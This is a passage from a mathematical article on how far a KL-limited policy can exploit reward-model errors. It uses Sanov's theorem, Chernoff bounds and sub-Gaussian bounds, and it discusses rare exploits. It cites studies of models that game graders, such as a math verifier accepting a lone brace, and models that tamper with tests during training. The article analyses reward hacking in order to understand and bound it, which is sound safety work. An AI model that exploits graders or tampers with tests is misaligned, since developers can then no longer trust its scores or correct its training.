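0.70⁴⁶ × 0.25³¹ × 0.05²³ = 1.9 × 10⁻⁵⁶.

But there are 100!/(46! 31! 23!) = 8.0 × 10⁴³ such sequences, and together their probability is 1.5 × 10⁻¹².

In general, let ν be the list of proportions in a sample, which is itself a probability distribution over outputs. Its *entropy* is H(ν) = −Σ ν(y) log ν(y). Each sequence with these proportions has base probability

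exp( −n( H(ν) + KL(ν‖π0) ) ),

and the number of such sequences is roughly exp(nH(ν)). When we multiply the two, the entropy cancels and only exp(−n KL(ν‖π0)) remains. The KL divergence is thus what is left of a sequence's improbability after allowing for the number of sequences like it.

The word "roughly" conceals a factor that we can bound. Suppose the draws came from ν itself. Every sequence with proportions ν would then have probability exp(−nH(ν)). Their total can't exceed 1, so there are at most exp(nH(ν)) of them. For draws from ν, moreover, no composition is likelier than ν, and with k possible outputs there are at most (n + 1)ᵏ compositions. The composition ν therefore has a probability of at least 1/(n + 1)ᵏ, which gives a lower limit on the number of sequences. Dembo and Zeitouni combine the two limits into

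(n + 1)⁻ᵏ exp(−n KL(ν‖π0)) ≤ P0(proportions equal ν) ≤ exp(−n KL(ν‖π0)).

A power of n is negligible beside an exponential in n. The same fact lets us go from one composition to a whole set of them. If Γ is a set of distributions, the probability that the sample's proportions fall in Γ is a sum of at most (n + 1)ᵏ terms, so it is at most (n + 1)ᵏ times the largest term. The exponent then depends only on the member of Γ that is nearest to π0 in KL divergence:

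−(1/n) log P0(proportions in Γ) → the minimum of KL(ν‖π0) over ν in Γ.

Sanov (1957) proved this theorem in *On the probability of large deviations of random magnitudes*. The limit does not hold for every set Γ. If Γ contained only the tilted policy for the three answers, whose probabilities involve the cube root of 7, no finite sample could match it exactly, so the probability would be zero for every n. The limit does hold for any convex set with a nonempty interior, and the set of distributions with average error at least x is one whenever x is below the largest error.

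According to *Large deviation theory*, a page of historical sources from Stellenbosch University, the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann discovered Sanov's main theorem 80 years before Sanov did, when counting the ways that particles can share a fixed amount of energy.

### From Sanov to Cramér

A sample's average error depends only on its proportions. It is Eν[X], the average of X under ν. So "the average error is at least x" is the statement that ν lies in the set

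Γ = { ν : Eν[X] ≥ x },

and Sanov's theorem gives the exponent as the least KL(ν‖π0) among distributions with average error at least x. This is the problem that a KL-limited policy faces, with sample proportions in place of a policy, and its minimum is I(x).

*Cramér from Sanov*, a one-page note from the Technical University of Munich, gives two proofs that the two formulas for the exponent are equal. The first uses Lagrange multipliers and recovers the tilted distribution. The second needs hardly any calculation. Cramér's theorem gives the exponent of a certain probability as the supremum of tx − Λ(t), and Sanov's theorem gives the exponent of the same probability as a least KL divergence. A probability has only one exponent, so the two formulas must be equal. This is the same equality that the Donsker–Varadhan inequality established for policies.

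With the three answers, a sample of a hundred can average exactly 1 in several ways, some much more likely than others. A hundred middling answers in a row would do it, but this has probability 0.25¹⁰⁰, or 6 × 10⁻⁶¹. Samples with counts of 54, 19 and 27 and with counts of 46, 31 and 23 also both average exactly 1, but the first is about 40 times less likely. Its divergence from the base policy is 0.263 nats, against 0.2245 for the second, and this difference of about 0.04 nats per answer is multiplied by 100 in a sample of a hundred.

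### What an unlucky sample looks like

If some compositions with a high average are much more likely than others, a tester who sees a high average can guess which composition produced it. When 100 base samples average 1 or more, their proportions will be within a few percentage points of 46, 31 and 23 per cent, the probabilities of the tilted policy.

This is the *conditional limit theorem*. *The least unlikely way maximizes entropy* (2015), a chapter of Tel Aviv University lecture notes, states it for a finite set of outputs. If x lies between the base policy's average error and the largest error, then given a sample average of at least x, the sample's proportions converge in probability to the tilted policy whose average is x.

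The proof builds on Sanov's theorem. Because KL divergence is strictly convex in ν and Γ is convex, the tilted policy is the only distribution in Γ with the smallest divergence. Any distribution in Γ outside a small neighbourhood of the tilted policy therefore has a divergence larger by at least some fixed δ > 0. Samples with such an empirical distribution are less likely by a factor of about exp(−nδ), so for large n they make up almost none of the samples that reach x.

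Convexity matters because it rules out ties for the distribution nearest to the base policy. If the tester kept samples whose average was either very high or very low, two distributions could be equally near, and a kept sample might resemble either. *Sanov property, generalized I-projection and a conditional limit theorem* (1984) covers convex sets in general and derives the probability of a rare sample together with its conditional distribution.

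Dembo and Zeitouni call the result the Gibbs conditioning principle, after its use in statistical mechanics, and state it for individual draws. Given a high sample average, each answer has approximately the distribution πt, and any fixed number of the answers behave like independent draws from πt as n grows. For example, suppose a machine draws batches of 100 answers from the base policy, discards every batch whose average error is below 1, and shows the user one answer from a remaining batch. That answer's distribution is very close to the policy that reaches an average error of 1 with the least KL divergence, even though no training took place.

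### Turning a budget into a probability

Since V is the inverse of I, we can read the exploitable-error curve as a statement about chance. V(D) is the amount by which the average error of n base samples exceeds its expected value with probability about exp(−nD):

P0(average of X over n draws ≥ V(D)) ≈ exp(−nD).

For the three answers, V(0.854) = 1.314, so the average of ten draws from the base policy is at least 1.314 points above its expected value with probability at most exp(−10 × 0.854) = exp(−8.54), or about 1 in 5,000.

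The correspondence is exact at the saturation budget, log 20. The average of n draws reaches its highest possible value only if every draw is the worst answer, which has probability 0.05ⁿ = exp(−n log 20).

KL divergence also describes how quickly samples distinguish a policy from the base policy, even if the policy is not tilted. Suppose an auditor must decide whether n answers came from the base policy or from another known policy π. Among tests that nearly always detect π, the best one mistakes the base policy for π with probability about exp(−n KL(π‖π0)). Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare call this result Stein's lemma, though notes from Tel Aviv University quote a textbook that credits the proof to Chernoff and says Stein denied having proved it. At 0.2245 nats, going by the exponent alone, it takes about 60 answers to reduce the probability of this error to one in a million. A small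 KL budget therefore also makes the change in the policy slow to detect.

### An exact identity and an approximate probability

The two readings of V differ in how exact they are. The KL identity holds for a single policy giving a single answer, without a sample size, a limit or an independence assumption.

The probability statement concerns many independent draws, and the sign ≈ leaves out a factor that can be large. Bahadur and Rao (1960), in *On deviations of the sample mean*, determined that factor. The exact formula from the lower-bound proof shows where it comes from. Under the tilted policy, the total raw error of 100 draws has mean 100 and standard deviation 11.7, so each whole number near 100 has probability of about 0.034. The formula weights a total of 100 fully and multiplies the weight by exp(−t) = 0.523 for each further point. The sum is

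0.034 × (1 + 0.523 + 0.523² + …) = 0.034/(1 − 0.523) = 0.071.

The true probability is thus about 7 per cent of Chernoff's bound, or one in 80 billion where the bound gives one in 5.6 billion. In general the prefactor for errors spaced one point apart is

1 / ( (1 − exp(−t)) √(2πnΛ″(t)) ).

When the errors don't fall on an evenly spaced grid, t replaces 1 − exp(−t), and the result agrees with Cramér's leading term. In both cases the prefactor shrinks like 1/√n, too slowly to affect the limiting exponent.

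| Draws n | Chernoff's bound | Probability of an average error of 1 or more | −(1/n) log of that probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 1.204 |
| 10 | 0.106 | 0.021 | 0.387 |
| 100 | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.251 |
| 1,000 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁹⁸ | 7.0 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 0.228 |

The last column falls toward 0.2245 but always stays above it, because Chernoff's bound is an upper bound. Estimating V from samples of the base policy will therefore give too low a value if exp(−nD) is treated as exact. For example, a tester who found that 2.1 per cent of ten-answer batches averaged 1 or more would conclude that a policy needs 0.387 nats to reach that average, when it needs only 0.2245. With 0.387 nats, the policy could have an exploited error of 0.82 instead of the 0.60 the tester would expect.

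The probability also depends on how the tester draws the answers. Suppose the tester keeps a log of 200 answers in exactly the base policy's proportions, 140, 50 and 10, and picks 100 of them without replacement. Even if the sample includes all ten of the worst answers and all fifty middling ones, its total error is 80, so the average can't exceed 0.8 and an average of 1 is impossible. Dembo and Zeitouni derive the different rate function that applies to such draws. The largest error a policy can exploit within a given KL budget stays the same, because it doesn't depend on how answers are drawn.

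Training also has no counterpart to n. The budget D is a divergence per answer, and n is the size of an imagined sample, not the number of training steps or of answers the reward model has scored. We can make exp(−nD) as small as we like by imagining a larger sample, without changing the policy.

For the same reason, a tiny exp(−nD) is not evidence that training is unlikely to produce the error. Someone drawing batches of 100 from the base policy would need about 80 billion batches, on average, to get one whose average error reaches 1. After training has moved the policy to the tilted distribution, about half of all batches reach that average. Training moves the policy there by repeatedly raising the probability of answers that score well, so if the score overrates the worst answer, each update can make that answer more likely.

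## Normal error, and many small errors that add up: square-root growth

A language model has too many possible answers to list with their errors, so we have to estimate V for a real model from the distribution of those errors. The normal distribution gives the simplest curve. If the errors are normal with standard deviation σ, then V(D) = σ√(2D), so the exploited error grows with the square root of the budget. Most other error distributions give nearly the same curve at small budgets, and sums of many independent errors stay close to it up to much larger budgets.

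### The normal curve

A centred normal error has a density proportional to exp(−x²/(2σ²)). Tilting multiplies this density by exp(tx). Completing the square splits the combined exponent in two:

tx − x²/(2σ²) = σ²t²/2 − (x − σ²t)²/(2σ²).

The last term is the exponent of a normal density with mean σ²t and the same standard deviation σ. The term before it doesn't depend on x, so it is the log of the factor that rescaling has to remove:

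Λ(t) = σ²t²/2.

Tilting therefore slides the whole bell curve to the right by σ²t without changing its width. The rate function is the largest value of tx − σ²t²/2, which occurs at t = x/σ²:

I(x) = x²/(2σ²).

Setting I(x) equal to D and solving for x gives

V(D) = σ√(2D).

A budget of 2 nats allows an exploited error of 2σ, 8 nats allow 4σ, and 10 nats allow 4.47σ. Doubling the error requires four times the budget. Ziegler and colleagues used an 8-nat target in one set of runs. With normal errors, the worst policy at that target would have an average error of 4σ, which the base policy exceeds only about once in 32,000 answers.

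The square-root curve is also vertical at D = 0, so very small budgets allow more error than one might expect. Cutting the budget by a factor of 100, from 2 nats to 0.02, cuts the exploited error only by a factor of 10, from 2σ to 0.2σ.

With a penalty of β points per nat instead of a cap, the policy that maximises error has tilt t = 1/β, so its exploited error is σ²/β and its divergence is σ²/(2β²). If the reward model gets worse and σ doubles, the exploited error doubles under a cap but quadruples under a fixed penalty. *Worst-case sensitivity* (2020) reports a similar contrast for small changes to other distributions, where the worst case grows with the square root of a cap but linearly in the parameter that loosens a penalty (here 1/β).

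The ceiling σ√(2D) holds whenever Λ(t) is at most σ²t²/2 for every t > 0, even if the errors are not exactly normal, because a smaller Λ can only lower the infimum that defines V. Distributions that also meet this condition for t < 0 are called *sub-Gaussian*, and Mroueh uses the condition to bound the gain in reward by the same square-root formula. The fair coin is sub-Gaussian with σ = 1, because log cosh t never exceeds t²/2.

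The square-root ceiling also holds for any error with a limited range, if half the range replaces σ. This is a form of Pinsker's inequality, and it can be loose. The three answers have errors from 0 to 3, so the ceiling at 0.2245 nats is 1.5 × √(2 × 0.2245) = 1.005, while the true value is 0.600. Mroueh also doubts that the inequality suits reward models, most of which end in a linear layer with no built-in maximum score.

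### Small budgets and skewness

Near t = 0, the cumulant generating function of any centred error with finite Λ around zero has the series

Λ(t) = σ²t²/2 + κ₃t³/6 + …,

where κ₃ is the *third cumulant*, which for a centred error is simply E0[X³]. Substituting the series into the formula for V gives

V(D) = inf over t > 0 of { D/t + σ²t/2 + κ₃t²/6 + … }.

When D is small, the best t is small too, and the first two terms dominate. Together they are smallest at t = √(2D)/σ, where they add up to σ√(2D). The third term shifts the best t slightly. But a slight shift away from the minimum of the first two terms changes their sum only to second order, so we can evaluate the third term at the old t. Its value there is κ₃/6 × 2D/σ², and therefore

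V(D) = σ√(2D) + κ₃D/(3σ²) + terms of order D^(3/2).

Lam (2013), in *Robust Sensitivity Analysis for Stochastic Systems*, published both terms, using a longer derivation that solves for t as a series in √D. Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2015), in *Path-space information bounds for uncertainty quantification and sensitivity analysis of stochastic dynamics*, give the first term and note that the same method would yield more. The ingredients are much older. In 1938, Cramér had already expanded the rate function as

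I(x) = x²/(2σ²) − κ₃x³/(6σ⁶) − …,

and inverting that series produces the same skewness term. Rey-Bellet calls the leading square-root law classical and proves it under a weaker condition, that Λ(t) is close to σ²t²/2 for small positive t. Negative t doesn't matter because it describes policies that reduce the error.

For the three answers, σ² is 0.54 and κ₃ is 0.888, so the expansion is 1.039√D + 0.548D.

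| Budget D (nats) | First term | Both terms | True V(D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0135 | 0.121 | 0.128 | 0.128 |
| 0.2245 | 0.492 | 0.615 | 0.600 |
| 0.854 | 0.960 | 1.428 | 1.314 |
| 2.107 | 1.508 | 2.663 | 2.208 |

The two-term expansion is an approximation, not a ceiling. At 2.107 nats it gives an exploited error above 2.6, which no policy can reach.

Positive skewness means that the largest errors are overratings, as they are here. Tilting toward these errors makes them more common, which widens the spread of errors that the policy can exploit next. The variance under the tilted policy is Λ″(t) = σ² + κ₃t + …, so κ₃ is the rate at which the variance grows as tilting begins. A normal error has κ₃ = 0, and its variance stays constant. If κ₃ is negative, the long tail consists of answers whose scores are far too low, and tilting away from them leaves less variation to exploit.

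Lam points out that the *lowest* reachable average has the same expansion with the sign of the first term reversed. At 0.2245 nats, the formula gives 0.37 as the most a policy could lower the average error of the three answers, and the true maximum is 0.36. Under the same limit, a policy could raise the average by 0.60. If the error were normal with the same variance, a policy could shift the average by up to 0.49 in either direction.

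Lam wanted the expansion for problems such as the waiting time of the hundredth customer in a queue, where the exact worst case is hard to compute but a simulation of the baseline model can estimate the coefficients. A tester could likewise estimate σ and κ₃ from the base policy's answers, without averaging exponentials. But the estimate of κ₃ still depends on seeing the rare errors. In the three-answer example, 99 per cent of κ₃ comes from the worst answer, which the base policy gives one time in twenty.

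How small a budget has to be depends on the *skewness*, κ₃/σ³. The second term catches up with the first at

D = 18/skewness²,

and the expansion is only trustworthy well below that. For the three answers this budget is 3.6 nats, but for an exploit that the base policy produces once in a million answers it is about 0.00002 nats, so the square-root law is of no practical use there.

### Adding up independent errors

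Now suppose that the total error of an answer is a sum of m parts, X = X₁ + … + Xm, and that under the base policy the parts are independent and have the same distribution. The parts could be the sentences of an answer or its tokens. Write Λ₁ and V₁ for the curves of a single part, and let σ and κ₃ now describe a single part as well. As in the proof of Chernoff's bound, independence makes the cumulant generating functions of the parts add up:

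log E0[exp(t(X₁ + … + Xm))] = mΛ₁(t).

The exploitable-error curve of the sum is therefore

V(D) = inf over t > 0 of { (D + mΛ₁(t))/t } = m × inf over t > 0 of { (D/m + Λ₁(t))/t } = m V₁(D/m).

The worst policy splits the budget equally among the parts and tilts each part separately. An unequal split can't produce a larger error, because V₁ is concave, so the last bit of budget given to a favoured part would gain at least as much elsewhere. Making the parts depend on each other doesn't help either, since the infimum is a limit on every policy. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, prove the corresponding result for rewards. If a model draws its tokens independently and the reward is a sum over tokens, the best policy within a KL budget also draws its tokens independently and gives each an equal share of the budget.

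Each part gets only D/m nats, so a long sum puts every part at the very beginning of its own curve, where the small-budget expansion is accurate. Multiplying that expansion by m gives

V(D) = σ√(2Dm) + κ₃D/(3σ²) + terms that shrink like 1/√m.

For a fixed budget, the first term grows with the square root of m, while the skewness term doesn't grow. A sum of many independent parts therefore approaches the normal curve even if none of the parts is close to normal.

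Suppose the error is the sum of 1,000 parts, each exponential with variance 1 and shifted to have mean zero, and the policy has a budget of 10 nats. The rate function of each part is x − log(1 + x). Each part gets 0.01 nats, and solving x − log(1 + x) = 0.01 gives x = 0.148, so the total exploited error is about 148. The normal formula gives √(2 × 10 × 1,000) = 141, and the skewness term adds 6.7, which accounts for nearly all of the difference.

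A *single* exponential error with the same total variance of 1,000 would allow an exploited error of about 399, because with an exponential tail the exploited error eventually grows almost in proportion to the KL budget. The next table divides the exploited error by the total's standard deviation, so that only the number of parts changes.

| Number of exponential parts | Budget per part (nats) | Exploited error, in standard deviations of the total | Two-term formula |
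|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 12.61 | 11.14 |
| 10 | 1 | 6.79 | 6.58 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 5.16 | 5.14 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 4.69 | 4.68 |
| No limit | 0 | 4.47 | 4.47 |

The normal formula is more accurate for V than for probabilities. With 1,000 exponential parts, the total is more than twice as likely to exceed its mean by 4.47 standard deviations as it would be under a normal distribution, an excess that Cramér's correction for skewness explains. But V is only 5 per cent above the value the normal formula gives, because a budget corresponds to the logarithm of a probability, and doubling a probability changes its logarithm by 0.7.

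Katsoulakis, Rey-Bellet and Wang (2016) proved the rule for sums in *Scalable Information Inequalities for Uncertainty Quantification* because ceilings based on the range of an error become useless in large systems. They had models of many interacting particles in mind, but the same problem arises with 1,000 fair coins that each add +1 or −1 to the error. The total error cannot exceed 1,000, yet at 10 nats Pinsker's inequality limits the exploited error only to 4,472, while the rule for sums limits it to 141.

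Independent parts with different distributions follow a similar rule. Their cumulant generating functions add, and the worst policy tilts every part by the same t. Suppose flattery and length contribute independent normal errors with standard deviations of 3 and 4 points. The total has a standard deviation of √(9 + 16) = 5, so a budget of 2 nats allows 10 points of exploited error. Adding the separate limits of 6 and 8 points would overstate this as 14. The policy uses 36 per cent of the budget on flattery and 64 per cent on length, in proportion to their variances.

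### A budget per answer or per token

Square-root growth in m assumes that the budget stays fixed as answers get longer. Yang and colleagues instead let it grow by δ nats per token. The rule for sums then gives V = m V₁(δ), which grows linearly with m.

Suppose each token has an independent normal error with standard deviation σ. A budget of 0.05 nats per token, or 10 nats over 200 tokens, allows an exploited error of up to 63σ. If answers become four times as long, this limit rises to 126σ under a fixed budget of 10 nats per answer, and to 253σ under a budget of 0.05 nats per token. Developers who report divergence per token should therefore also report answer length, since the same per-token divergence can allow very different amounts of error.

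### When the parts are not independent

Real language models choose each token based on the ones before it, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that independent tokens and additive rewards may not reflect real settings. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, relax the independence assumption. In their model, each token depends on a window of earlier tokens, and the reward is a sum of local terms, as can happen when developers penalise repetition or steer a text toward some attribute. The best policy within a KL budget still tilts the base policy, and far from the end of a long answer it settles into a fixed set of probabilities for the next token.

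This kind of short-range dependence changes the constant but not the square-root growth. Katsoulakis and colleagues show that σ² is replaced by the sum of the covariances between one part and every part, including itself. If the correlation is one half between neighbouring parts and halves with each further step, the sum is 3σ², and a long answer allows √3 ≈ 1.73 times as much exploited error as it would if its parts were independent.

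Errors that extend over the whole answer are more serious. Suppose that 1,000 normal parts, each with variance 1, have a correlation of just 0.01 with one another, however far apart they are. The variance of the total is then

1,000 × (1 + 999 × 0.01) = 10,990,

instead of 1,000. At 10 nats the exploitable error rises from 141 to 469. As m grows, the shared component contributes an error proportional to m and eventually swamps the independent ones, which grow only like √m.

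Reward models are likely to make errors of this shared kind because they usually score an answer as a whole. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which a network condenses the prompt and the complete answer into one list of numbers, and the score is a weighted sum of that list. A weight that rewards confident wording applies to the entire answer at once. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) likewise measures several biases by properties of the whole answer, such as its length in characters or the share of its tokens that also appear in the question. *Reward Bias Substitution* adds another bias, sensitivity to the style of the model that wrote the answer.

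Liu and colleagues tested five reward models on pairs of answers in which style conflicted with human preference. Four of the models scored the preferred answer higher in only 20 to 36 per cent of pairs, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Independent errors on individual tokens would favour the two answers about equally often, so they can't easily explain a result below chance. Adjusting the final weights to reduce the influence of a few attributes, such as length and confidence, raised accuracy by an average of 18 percentage points across the five models. Because the test uses pairs in which style misleads, it shows that shared errors exist but not how large they are in ordinary answers.

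A preference for length fits the sum model least well. Each extra sentence may add a little to the score, as in a sum, but the rule for sums holds m fixed, while the policy chooses how many sentences to write. A policy that can lengthen its answers can therefore raise all of these small errors together by changing one quantity.

The formula σ√(2D) can still hold for a reward model that scores whole answers, if σ is the standard deviation of the whole answer's error and that error is close to normal. But an answer's length in tokens is not evidence that its error is close to normal. If most of the error comes from two or three attributes of the answer, that is too few for their sum to become normal, and the exploitable error at 10 nats depends on the tail of each attribute's distribution.

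## A rare exploit: a small budget can make it common

Some scoring errors are zero for almost every answer and large for a few answers that the base policy hardly ever gives, so their distribution looks nothing like a bell curve. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested a language model fine-tuned to check mathematics answers. It graded ordinary answers with about 98 per cent accuracy, yet it accepted a lone opening brace, "{", as the correct answer to 63 per cent of problems.

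### The exact curve

Suppose the score overrates one class of outputs, the exploit, by M points and scores everything else correctly. If the base policy produces the exploit with probability p, its average error is pM. A policy that produces it with probability q has an average error of qM, so its exploited error is M(q − p). This is largest at the highest q that a budget of D nats allows.

The divergence of any such policy splits into parts:

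KL(π‖π0) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) + qK₁ + (1 − q)K₂.

Here K₁ is the divergence between the two policies' distributions over the exploits alone, and K₂ is the same for all other outputs. Neither can be negative, and both are zero if the new policy keeps the base policy's proportions within each class. Changing those proportions uses up budget without adding error, so the highest q solves

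q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) = D,

and V(D) = M(q − p). The tilted policy does the same thing, because it multiplies the odds of the exploit by exp(tM) and leaves the proportions within each class alone. The candid and flattering answers were an example with p = 0.1 and M = 2. At q = 1 only log(1/p) is left on the left-hand side, and this is the saturation budget.

For an exploit that the base policy produces once in a million answers, the numbers are as follows.

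| Budget D (nats) | Highest exploit frequency q | D/log(1/p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.00027% | 0.000007% |
| 0.001 | 0.023% | 0.007% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 7.2% |
| 2 | 17.9% | 14.5% |
| 6.2 | 50% | 45% |
| 10 | 76% | 72% |
| 13.8 | 100% | 100% |

A tenth of a nat is enough to make the exploit 12,000 times as common.

The curve does begin with the square-root growth that holds for most errors at small budgets, but only briefly. While q is small, writing q = rp turns the relation into

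r log r − r + 1 ≈ D/p,

so the growth depends only on the ratio of D to p. At D = p/100 the exploit becomes 14 per cent more frequent, as the square-root law predicts. At D = p it becomes e ≈ 2.72 times as frequent, where the law predicts 2.41, and at D = 100p it becomes 38 times as frequent, where the law predicts 15. The law therefore fails once D passes p, which here is a millionth of a nat.

After that, a different approximation takes over. Rearranging the exact relation and dropping a term no larger than about p gives

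q ≈ (D + H(q)) / log(1/p),

where H(q) = −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q) is at most log 2. The frequency thus stays above the straight line D/log(1/p), but never by more than 5 percentage points when p is one in a million. In relative terms the line is poor at first, since the true frequency is three times as high at 0.001 nats. It is 31 per cent higher at 1 nat and 5 per cent higher at 10. Growth then stops at 13.8 nats.

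Making the exploit rarer helps little, because p enters through its logarithm. If the base policy produced the exploit once in a billion answers instead of once in a million, a KL budget of 1 nat would still let the new policy produce it in 5.9 per cent of answers.

### Two approximations that miss in opposite directions

The exploit's error has variance M²p(1 − p), so the formula for normal errors, σ√(2D), gives about M√(2pD). At 1 nat this is 0.0014M, while the true value is 0.095M, about 67 times as large.

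The formula fails because it assumes the variance stays at the base policy's value. When the exploit has frequency q, the variance is M²q(1 − q), which at a KL divergence of 1 nat is about 86,000 times its starting value. The formula isn't an upper bound here either, because a rare exploit badly violates the condition Λ(t) ≤ σ²t²/2.

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, applies the range-based ceiling from Pinsker's inequality to proxy error. A policy with divergence D can change the probability of any set of outputs by at most √(D/2), so if errors lie in an interval of width M, their average can change by at most M√(D/2). This ceiling always holds, but for the one-in-a-million exploit at 1 nat it is 0.71M, about seven times the true value. From 2 nats onward it is at least M, a limit that already follows from the width of the interval.

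Pinsker's bound is loose here because it has to hold for every p. An exploit that the base policy produces a quarter of the time could reach an exploited error of 0.66M at 1 nat, so no bound that ignores p could be much lower than Pinsker's 0.71M. *Minimum KL-divergence on complements of L1 balls* (2012) shows that at small budgets Pinsker's constant is tight for distributions in which some set of outputs has probability one half, and loose for others.

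Erik Ordentlich and Marcelo Weinberger found a version that takes p into account, and *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) gives a short proof of it. For a rare exploit, their bound is close to M√(D/log(1/p)). Rey-Bellet gives another valid bound, a form of Bernstein's inequality, which adds a term for the largest possible error to the variance formula:

V(D) ≤ σ√(2D) + aD/3,

where a is the largest value of X, here almost exactly M.

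| Exploited error as a fraction of M | D = 0.1 | D = 1 | D = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance formula (not a bound) | 0.0004 | 0.0014 | 0.0045 |
| Exact | 0.012 | 0.095 | 0.763 |
| Bernstein | 0.034 | 0.33 | above 1 |
| Ordentlich and Weinberger | 0.085 | 0.27 | 0.85 |
| Pinsker | 0.22 | 0.71 | above 1 |

The exact curve also bounds the exploited error for any error that lies between 0 and M and averages pM under the base policy. Because exp(tx) is a convex function of x, it lies on or below the straight line joining its values at 0 and M throughout that range. Replacing every error with a lottery between 0 and M that has the same average therefore never lowers Λ(t) or V. Rey-Bellet proves a more general form of this result. The two-valued exploit is thus the worst case for a given average and range, so the 9.5 per cent in the first table limits the exploited error to 0.095M for any error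 in that range with an average of M/1,000,000.

The variance does give a true bound if developers limit the *chi-squared divergence*, which is the base-policy average of (π/π0 − 1)². Rey-Bellet notes the classical inequality that exploited error is at most σ times the square root of this divergence. A chi-squared limit of 1 would keep the one-in-a-million exploit's probability to about 0.1 per cent. The worst policy at 1 nat of KL has a chi-squared divergence of about 9,000. KL penalises very large increases in the exploit's probability much less because it takes the logarithm of the factor by which a policy multiplies that probability.

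### What a clean sample can rule out

A tester who draws 10,000 answers from the base policy has a 99 per cent chance of never seeing the one-in-a-million exploit. If the exploit doesn't appear, every measured error is zero, and so is the estimated variance. The formula σ√(2D) then gives an exploitable error of zero at every budget. Wahi similarly argues that when a language model is used as a judge, a class of mistakes can be too rare to affect its measured agreement with reference labels and still dominate the outputs of a policy optimised against it.

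If n answers contain no exploit, the tester can only rule out values of p above about 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence. After 10,000 clean answers, p could still be 0.0003, and a policy 1 nat away could produce the exploit 18 per cent of the time. A million clean answers, a hundred times as many, lower this only to 10.5 per cent. Both figures assume that the tester would recognise the exploit on seeing it.

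Sampling also can't distinguish between very small probabilities. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that when a behaviour's probability is well below 1/n, the average over n samples is almost always zero, whether the probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. The difference has a fairly small effect on exploitable error, because a policy with a budget of 1 nat can raise the behaviour's frequency to 5.2 per cent in the first case and 2.4 per cent in the second.

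An estimate of p therefore only has to get the order of magnitude roughly right, since a tenfold error changes the saturation budget by just 2.3 nats. Researchers have started to build methods for such estimates. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) considers how likely different queries are to elicit a behaviour and extrapolates from the highest of those probabilities. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) estimates how much probability lies in a region of the model's internal activations. It also warns that finding a failure is not the same as estimating its probability. Finding an exploit by red-teaming shows that p is positive, but the budget the exploit needs depends on how large p is.

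### What the budget allows and what training finds

Lyu and colleagues searched 174,760 answers from a small language model for 14 families of known exploits, including the lone brace and the bare phrase "Thought process:". They found 19, a base rate of about one in 9,200. If a judge accepted all of them, the saturation budget would be 9.1 nats, and a budget of 1 nat would allow the exploits to make up 16 per cent of answers.

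Training came nowhere near that. Even with no KL penalty to limit its divergence, the model did not learn to exploit the judge in 300 steps of 256 answers each. Training can reinforce only what the policy produces, and in one such run, against the verifier that accepted the brace so often, only 5 of 76,800 answers contained any of the exploits.

Lyu and colleagues then raised the base rates by adding exploits to the fine-tuning data. Exploitation followed in 12 of their main runs, and in all 12 the first exploit to take over was the one with the highest product of base probability and acceptance rate. Each had received between 234 and 804 rewards before its frequency rose sharply. A one-in-a-million exploit would appear about once in 3,900 of these training steps. As the base probability p falls, the frequency that a budget allows falls slowly, with the logarithm of 1/p, but the initial rate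 of discovery falls in direct proportion to p. Discovery also limits best-of-n, since it can only return an answer it has drawn.

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) saw a similar effect in programming tasks where a model could earn its reward by tampering with the tests. Six of eight models did not learn to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. After fine-tuning on examples of which 1.2 per cent contained cheating, these six still began reinforcement learning with cheating rates near zero. One ended above 96 per cent, while others again did not learn to cheat.

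Training may not favour the exploit over correct answers, even if the policy finds it. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, consider a score that is 1 for accepted answers and 0 for the rest. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies the probability of every accepted answer by the same factor, so the ratio of exploits to correct answers does not change. Suppose the base policy answers correctly 40 per cent of the time and uses the exploit once in a million answers. A policy that gives only accepted answers, in their old proportions, has a KL divergence of 0.92 nats from the base policy and uses the exploit 2.5 times in a million. If correct answers were also one in a million, half of all accepted answers would be exploits. This fits the experiments of Lyu and colleagues, in which exploitation occurred only on hard prompts. However, Li and colleagues show that the ratio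 can change in real training because prompts share the model's parameters.

When the exploit outscores everything else, a penalty controls its frequency much less smoothly than a cap does. Suppose all answers have the same true value, so that the exploit leads by M points and the penalty multiplies its odds by exp(M/β). Halving the penalty from β = M/10 to β = M/20 then raises the frequency of the one-in-a-million exploit from 2.2 per cent to 99.8 per cent.

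A strong enough penalty prevents this, but it also discourages good answers that are rare, because a correct answer with a base probability of one in a million uses as much divergence as an exploit with the same probability. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports a model that exploited its grader 49.8 per cent of the time after training without regularisation. A policy-KL penalty reduced that rate to zero, but accuracy then stayed within three points of the untrained model's.

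### Errors the base policy never makes

If p is exactly zero, producing the exploit requires infinite KL, so no finite budget allows it, however large M is. Ganguly and Křetínský (2026), in *Robust Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty*, demonstrate this with a disaster to which the reference distribution gives probability zero. When they raised its loss from 50 to 1,000, the worst average loss within a KL limit did not change. The worst average loss within a limit on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move between outcomes, rose by 807.5.

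They regard this as a blind spot of KL, and it is one for an uncertain model of the world, because the model may be wrong about what is impossible. But if developers have actually capped a policy's divergence, the conclusion is correct, because the policy can't produce the output.

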